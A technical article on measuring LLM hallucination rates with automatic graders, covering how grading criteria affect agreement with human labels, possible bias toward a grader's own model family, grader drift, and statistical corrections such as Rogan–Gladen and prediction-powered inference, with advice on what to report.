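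### When the grader and the people use different criteria

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared seven graders' labels with human labels on 900 answers to open-domain questions. They took 300 questions from three public sets that cover trivia, questions that combine several facts, and common misconceptions. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300. One person labelled every answer and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. The agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81.

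Each question has one or more short reference answers, and there are two ways to use them. For an answer *a* and its references *R*, the two criteria are:

Faithfulness: *a* is hallucinated if ∃ *c* ∈ claims(*a*) such that *R* ⊭ *c*.

Factual correctness: *a* is hallucinated if ∃ *c* ∈ claims(*a*) such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is verifiable and false.

Here ∃ *c* means "there is a claim *c*", *R* ⊭ *c* means that the references don't support it, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that they contradict it. If the reference answer is "Paris", both criteria accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon". Both also reject "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is wrong. They differ on "Paris, on the Seine", which is true but adds a detail that isn't in the reference.

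The graders labelled the answers twice, once with a prompt for each criterion. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and the graders were not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual prompt, a correct detail missing from the reference did not count as a hallucination. The human labels followed the factual criterion. The table gives false positives, false negatives and kappa for four of the graders on Mistral-7B's 300 answers, of which the annotator had labelled 153 as hallucinated and 147 as sound.

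| Grader | Faithfulness prompt: FP / FN | Kappa | Factual prompt: FP / FN | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 0.02 | 40 / 17 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 / 2 | 0.19 | 32 / 24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 0.69 | 24 / 20 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 / 43 | 0.28 | 2 / 117 | 0.22 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated, a rate of 99%. With the factual prompt, it flagged 59%, while the annotator flagged 51%. Most of the 144 false positives under the faithfulness prompt were probably true additions, which the prompt told GPT-5.4 to reject, so they weren't necessarily grading mistakes.

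Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. It may have accepted true additions even when the prompt told it not to, which helped it here but would be a fault in a closed-domain task. Valjakka and colleagues didn't test why the two models differed.

The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, so the researchers ran GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured version of each criterion. The criterion mattered far more than the structure. Switching to the factual criterion raised kappa by 0.31 in the short version and 0.43 in the structured one, while adding structure to the factual prompt raised it by only 0.03.

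A grader can pass a test on simple examples and still miss most hallucinations in real answers. All seven graders passed a check of six easy cases, including a right answer with a true addition. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's real answers.

The study treats one person's labels as the truth, but the two annotators disagreed on about 10% of the answers they both labelled. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the first annotator on 11% of Gemma's answers, so it wasn't clearly worse than a second person. The study is also limited to questions in English and answers from small models. Nobody labelled the answers by the faithfulness criterion, so the results don't show how well the graders apply it.

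The answers were also short, and 258 of them stopped mid-text at a length limit. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the factual prompt was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on the cut-off ones, while the second annotator's fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. Length seems to be the main reason for the grader's drop. Among complete answers, the three best graders disagreed with the annotator on about 5% of the shortest and 18% of the longest. Graders may do even worse on full chatbot responses.

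### OpenAI's 75% agreement

For GPT-5, OpenAI checked the grader it used on ChatGPT traffic by having people judge claims the grader had extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in the grader.

If OpenAI is right, much of the disagreement came from errors that people missed. That is plausible, since the grader could search the web and people tire of looking things up. When Google DeepMind rechecked 100 disagreements between SAFE and crowd workers, it judged SAFE correct in 76.

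But the check may also have favoured the grader. OpenAI describes inspecting only the disagreements, which can't reveal errors that both sides missed. Reviewers who could see the grader's explanations may have been swayed by them. When people checked the claims that VeriScore, another claim checker, had rejected, it was right on only 65% of them. People also saw only the claims the grader had extracted, so they couldn't notice any it had skipped.

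The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong. If it had flagged 4.5% of the claims in the check too, people would have had to reject at least 20.5% of them, far more than the grader, to produce 25% disagreement. For the grader to flag more claims than people did, it must have flagged over 12.5% of the sample. OpenAI therefore probably included extra flagged claims, or claims from less accurate models, but it doesn't describe the sample.

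Correcting a reported hallucination rate requires knowing who was right when people and the grader disagreed, as an invented example shows. Suppose people checked 200 claims that the grader flagged and 200 that it passed, and disagreed with it on 80 of the flagged claims and 20 of the passed ones. Agreement is then 75%. Suppose also that the grader was right on 60 of the 80 disputed flags, so that 90% of its 200 flags were correct. If it was also right on the 20 disputed passes, a reported rate of 4.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 4%. If people were right on those 20, a tenth of the claims the grader passed are false, and the true rate is about 14%.

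To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how it chose the claims and how many fell into each of the four combinations of verdicts. It would also need reviewers who don't know which verdict came from the grader, and they would have to recheck some claims on which the two verdicts agreed.

Even much higher agreement can leave the same doubt. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to grade models' answers to questions about images, and GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers. About a tenth of the answers in the full study were hallucinated. If the same was true of the 200, GPT-4's sensitivity could be anywhere from 70%, if it missed six of the 20 hallucinated answers, to 100%, if all six mismatches were on sound answers.

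### Graders that favour their own family

A grader may be too lenient with models from its own family because it makes the same factual errors or favors their writing style. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 10% of responses, and the grader catches 60% of the hallucinated responses from the model in its own family and 80% of those from the other. If it flags no correct responses by mistake, it will report a rate of 6% for the model in its family and 8% for the other.

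Two of the graders that Valjakka and colleagues tested had also written some of the answers. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers that these two graders and an unrelated one, Qwen2.5-7B, missed when given the factual prompt.

| Grader | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% (own) | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 33% (own) | 40% |
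| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |

Gemma missed more of its own errors than of Llama's, but Qwen also missed more of Gemma's errors than of Llama's, which suggests that Gemma's were harder to catch. Llama missed more of its own errors than of Gemma's, the reverse of the other two graders. That could be self-preference, though Llama missed even more of Mistral's errors. The researchers don't claim these results show that self-grading is safe.

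Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes a similar comparison with newer graders, using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that does no better than chance has a J of 0. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 4 had a J of 0.18 when it graded its relative Gemma 3, and 0.53 when it graded Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, which isn't related to either model, had a similar gap, with 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3's biology answers were evidently hard for both graders, so Gemma 4's lower J on them doesn't look like an effect of grading a related model.

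The evidence for a family effect in hallucination grading is therefore weak, and Tamber and colleagues also found little sign of one. But a new pair of models could still show one, and a tester can check by adding a grader from an unrelated family and comparing both graders with human labels for each model. OpenAI reports no such comparison for o3, which graded both its own long answers and those of gpt-5-thinking.

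### When the grader changes

Graders can give different results from one run to the next. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice with the same prompts on the same answers. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 172 of Gemma's 300 answers in the main run and 180 in the second, so the reported rate rose from 57% to 60%. With the factual prompt, it made 36 mistakes on Llama's answers in the main run and 28 in the second. The cause could be random variation or an unannounced update by the provider.

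Small changes in a grader's specificity, the share of sound answers it passes, matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a grader catches 82% of hallucinated answers and has a specificity of 94%. If the tested model's true hallucination rate falls from 5% to 4%, the reported rate falls from 9.8% to 9.0%. But if the grader's specificity also slips to 93%, the reported rate rises to 10.0%, and the model appears to have got slightly worse.

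Using a dated version of the grader, if the provider offers one, prevents it from changing without notice. Testers should also keep a fixed set of human-labelled outputs and regrade it before every measurement. If they have to replace the grader, they should run the old and new graders on the same outputs, including some from earlier models, to avoid the problem with comparing Vectara's old and new leaderboards.

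### Why rare errors are hard to measure

GPT-5-mini with the factual prompt was one of the better graders of Gemma's answers. It caught 93 of the 114 hallucinated answers (82%) and passed 175 of the 186 sound ones (94%). Suppose these error rates carried over to a better model that hallucinates in 5% of its answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 would be hallucinated and 9,500 sound. The grader would catch about 408 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 562 of the 9,500. It would report about 970 hallucinations, a rate of 9.7%.

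If the model's predecessor had a true rate of 10%, the grader would report 13.5% for it. The reported rate would then have fallen by only 28% from one model to the next, even though the true rate had halved.

The same grader understates high rates. Gemma's true rate was 38%, but GPT-5-mini's grades put it at 35%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 24%, and below that the grader overstates the rate.

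At a true rate of 5%, a tester needs to know specificity far more precisely than sensitivity. If specificity is 1 point lower than the tester believes, the grader will flag almost 1 extra answer in every 100, while the same error in sensitivity means it will flag about 1 fewer in every 2,000. The 186 sound answers in this study give a margin of error of 3.4 points on specificity. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,100 sound answers with human labels.

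### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the reported one. The method is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The grader's flags come from hallucinated outputs that it catches and sound outputs that it wrongly flags:

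observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and so

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the observed rate of 9.7%, the corrected rate is (0.097 + 0.941 − 1) / (0.816 + 0.941 − 1) = 0.038 / 0.757 = 5.0%, the rate in the example.

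The denominator is Youden's J, so when J is close to 0, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. The result can also be negative. If this grader flagged only 5% of outputs, less than the 5.9% of sound outputs it is expected to flag by mistake, the formula would give −1.2%. A negative estimate means that there was chance variation in the sample or that the grader's specificity on these outputs is higher than the tester thought.

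Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction together with a confidence interval that allows for errors in its inputs. With *n* graded outputs, and human labels for *m*₁ hallucinated and *m*₀ sound ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ *r*(1 − *r*) / *n* + (1 − *h*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*₀ + *h*² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m*₁ ] / J²

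where *r* is the observed rate, *h* the corrected rate, *s* sensitivity and *c* specificity. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. (For small samples, the researchers add one success and one failure to the counts behind *s* and *c*, and make a similar adjustment to *r*.)

With 10,000 graded answers and the 300 human labels from the Gemma test, the corrected rate is 5.0% with a margin of 4.4 points, giving an interval from about 0.6% to 9.4%. About 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so grading another 100,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval.

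A tester who ignores the grader's mistakes would report a rate of 9.7%, plus or minus 0.6 points, and that interval is far from the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a weaker grader. For most of the true rates they tested, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

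Human labels are expensive, so a tester may want to measure the grader's errors on one model's answers and use them to correct another model's hallucination rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula is valid here only if the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers.

The results from Valjakka and colleagues show what can happen when a grader's sensitivity and specificity are measured on one model's answers and used to correct another model's rate. On Mistral's answers, GPT-5-mini with the factual prompt reported a hallucination rate of 53.7%, close to the annotator's 51.0%. Correcting it with the sensitivity and specificity measured on Gemma's answers gives 63.1%, which is much further from the annotator's rate. The grader had passed 94% of Gemma's sound answers but only 78% of Mistral's. As a result, the gap between the two models also grows, from 13 points by the annotator's labels to 19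 by the grader's and 25 after the correction.

Fiedler shows that the bias in a comparison like this grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is most serious when the grader is weak. In one set of simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the borrowed correction gave a more biased estimate of the gap than the raw labels did. On real exam questions, such a correction reversed the ranking of two models, with an interval that seemed to rule out the true order.

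Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the tester shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that using the same rates is safe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction, prediction-powered inference, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The tester has the grader label a large set of outputs, and has both the grader and people label a smaller random sample from the same source. The estimate is

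grader's rate on the large set + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labelled sample.

On average, the difference in brackets equals the true rate minus the grader's expected rate, so adding it cancels the grader's bias. This holds no matter how inaccurate the grader is, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random.

Suppose the grader labels 10,000 answers and flags 9.7% as hallucinations. In a separate sample of 500, people find 27 hallucinations (5.4%) and the grader flags 55 answers (11.0%). The corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 9.7% + 5.4% − 11.0% = 4.1%.

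The method removes the bias, but it doesn't always improve on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which in the notation above is

*r*(1 − *r*) / *n* + [ *d* − (*h* − *r*)² ] / *m*

where *m* is the number of answers with human labels and *d* is the share of answers on which the grader and people disagree. At a true rate of 5%, *d* is 0.95 × 5.9% + 0.05 × 18.4% = 6.5%. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 500, the variance is 0.0000088 + 0.0001264 = 0.0001351, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √0.0001351, or 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or 1.9 points. The tester would have done better to ignore the grader.

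This is because the grader makes mistakes more often than the model hallucinates. A typical sample of 500 has 25 hallucinations but about 33 disagreements between the grader and people. The plain method has to estimate the effect of these disagreements, which vary more from sample to sample than the hallucinations do. As a rough rule, when errors are rare, the plain method helps only if the grader disagrees with people less often than the model hallucinates.

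The exact condition follows from comparing the two variances. The plain method beats the human labels alone when

(share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) − (share of passed answers that are hallucinated) > ½ × (1 + *m*/*n*).

Here 42% of flagged answers and 1% of passed ones are hallucinated, a difference of 41 points. The plain method needs a difference of 52.5 points to help. With this grader, it starts to help once the true hallucination rate is above about 8%.

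### The tuned version

The plain method gives the grader full weight, and the tuned version reduces that weight when the grader is poor:

human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 gives the human rate alone. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the difference in the condition above multiplied by *n* / (*n* + *m*). In the example, the best λ is 0.41 × 10,000 / 10,500, or 0.39.

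A tester would estimate λ from the sample. If 22 of the 55 flagged answers were hallucinated (40%), and 5 of the 445 passed ones (1.1%), λ is 0.37 and the estimate is 5.4% + 0.37 × (9.7% − 11.0%) = 4.9%. This is slightly below the human figure of 5.4% because the grader flagged more answers in the sample (11.0%) than in the large set (9.7%), which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many hallucinations.

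A simpler calculation gives the same result. The grader flagged 9.8% of all 10,500 answers and passed the other 90.2%. Weighting the two shares from the sample by these percentages gives 40% × 9.8% + 1.1% × 90.2% = 4.9%.

The tuned margin of error equals the human-only margin multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*² × *n* / (*n* + *m*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's labels and human labels. For this grader, at a true rate of 5%, *ρ* is 0.56 and the margin falls from 1.9 percentage points to 1.6.

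| Method | Margin of error at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | ±0.6 points, but centred on 9.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | ±2.3 points |
| 500 human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±1.6 points |

The tuned version is as precise as about 710 human labels alone, so the 10,000 automatic grades add as much precision as about 210 more human labels. Automatically grading a million answers would reduce the margin only from 1.60 points to 1.59. To reduce it much further, the tester needs more human labels or a better grader.

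Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain method is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that the tuned version is the most precise possible for yes-or-no labels. In small samples, the estimate of λ is uncertain. The tester can learn very little about the best weight from a sample with only two or three hallucinations.

### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it still works when hallucinations are more common in the labelled sample than in the outputs the tester wants to measure. Suppose a tester corrects the 9.7% rate with labels from the Gemma test, in which 38.0% of answers were hallucinated and the grader flagged 34.7%. Rogan–Gladen gives 5.0%, which matches the true rate of 5%, while plain prediction-powered inference adds 3.3 points and gives 13.0%. It moves the rate in the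 wrong direction because, on the harder Gemma set, the grader missed hallucinations more often than it raised false alarms.

That advantage depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same when the hallucination rate changes. This assumption is reasonable if only the mix of hallucinated and sound answers differs. It is doubtful when the labelled answers are also shorter, easier to check or written by another model, as Mistral's results show.

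The safest approach is to label a random sample of the outputs being measured, separately for each model, and use the tuned method. Rogan–Gladen is a fallback for testers who have only older labels but have good reason to think the grader's error rates still apply.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also improves on human labels alone only if the grader is very accurate. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be about 96% when the true rate is 5%, and about 99% when it is 1%, even with unlimited automatic grading. They tested seven graders on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

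If people label 150 flagged answers and 150 passed ones instead of a random sample, the tester can still get the tuned estimate by weighting each group's hallucinated share by that group's share of all answers. In the example, this would give a margin of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a random sample of 300. But the formula understates the margin here, because only one or two of the 150 passed answers would be hallucinated. Labeling more passed answers would be better.

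### Claims from the same response

The formulas so far assume that the labels are independent. Labels for claims in the same response aren't, because the model's errors tend to cluster, and so do the grader's. For example, if the grader finds the wrong web page for a person, it may mislabel every claim about them.

Suppose a tester checks 500 responses with 10 claims each and finds that 5% of the 5,000 claims are false. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. Correlation between claims in the same response multiplies that margin by √(1 + (*k* − 1)*w*), where *k* is the number of claims per response and *w* is the correlation between two of them. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is √2.8 = 1.67, and the margin is 1.0 percentage point. The 5,000 claims then provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones.

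Testers don't have to estimate the correlation, because they can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 responses at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the claims in each response together.
2. Calculate the share of false claims in this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

For a corrected rate, the tester resamples the graded responses and the human-labelled ones separately, and recalculates the whole correction each time. To compare two models on the same prompts, Fiedler recommends resampling prompts and keeping both models' answers to each prompt together. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.81, and similarly resampling whole questions, each with all three models' answers, gave an interval from 0.73 to 0.88.

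Clustering also affects how many claims to label in each response. Labelling one claim from each of 500 responses provides more information than labelling every claim in 50 responses. But once an annotator has researched a person, checking the next claim about them is quick, so two or three claims per response may be a good compromise.

### What to publish with the rate

The three recent pieces of guidance complement each other. Valjakka and colleagues want testers to state their criterion, write it into the grader's prompt, and test the grader against human labels based on the same criterion. Lee and colleagues ask for a corrected rate with an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the graded outputs and the human labels. Fiedler also asks for the grader's accuracy on each model separately.

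For the invented example, a report that follows this advice could be short:

The model hallucinated in an estimated 4.9% of answers (95% interval 3.2% to 6.6%). An answer counts as hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. An automatic grader labelled 10,500 answers and flagged 9.8% as hallucinated. People labelled a random 500 of these answers without seeing the grader's labels. The grader and the people agreed that 22 were hallucinated and 440 were not. The grader alone flagged another 33, and the people alone flagged another 5. We estimated the 4.9% rate by combining both sets of labels with tuned prediction-powered inference.

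The four counts are the most useful part because a reader can use them to calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa, repeat the correction, or try another one. The tester should also report the grader's exact version and prompt, since the counts apply only to that combination.
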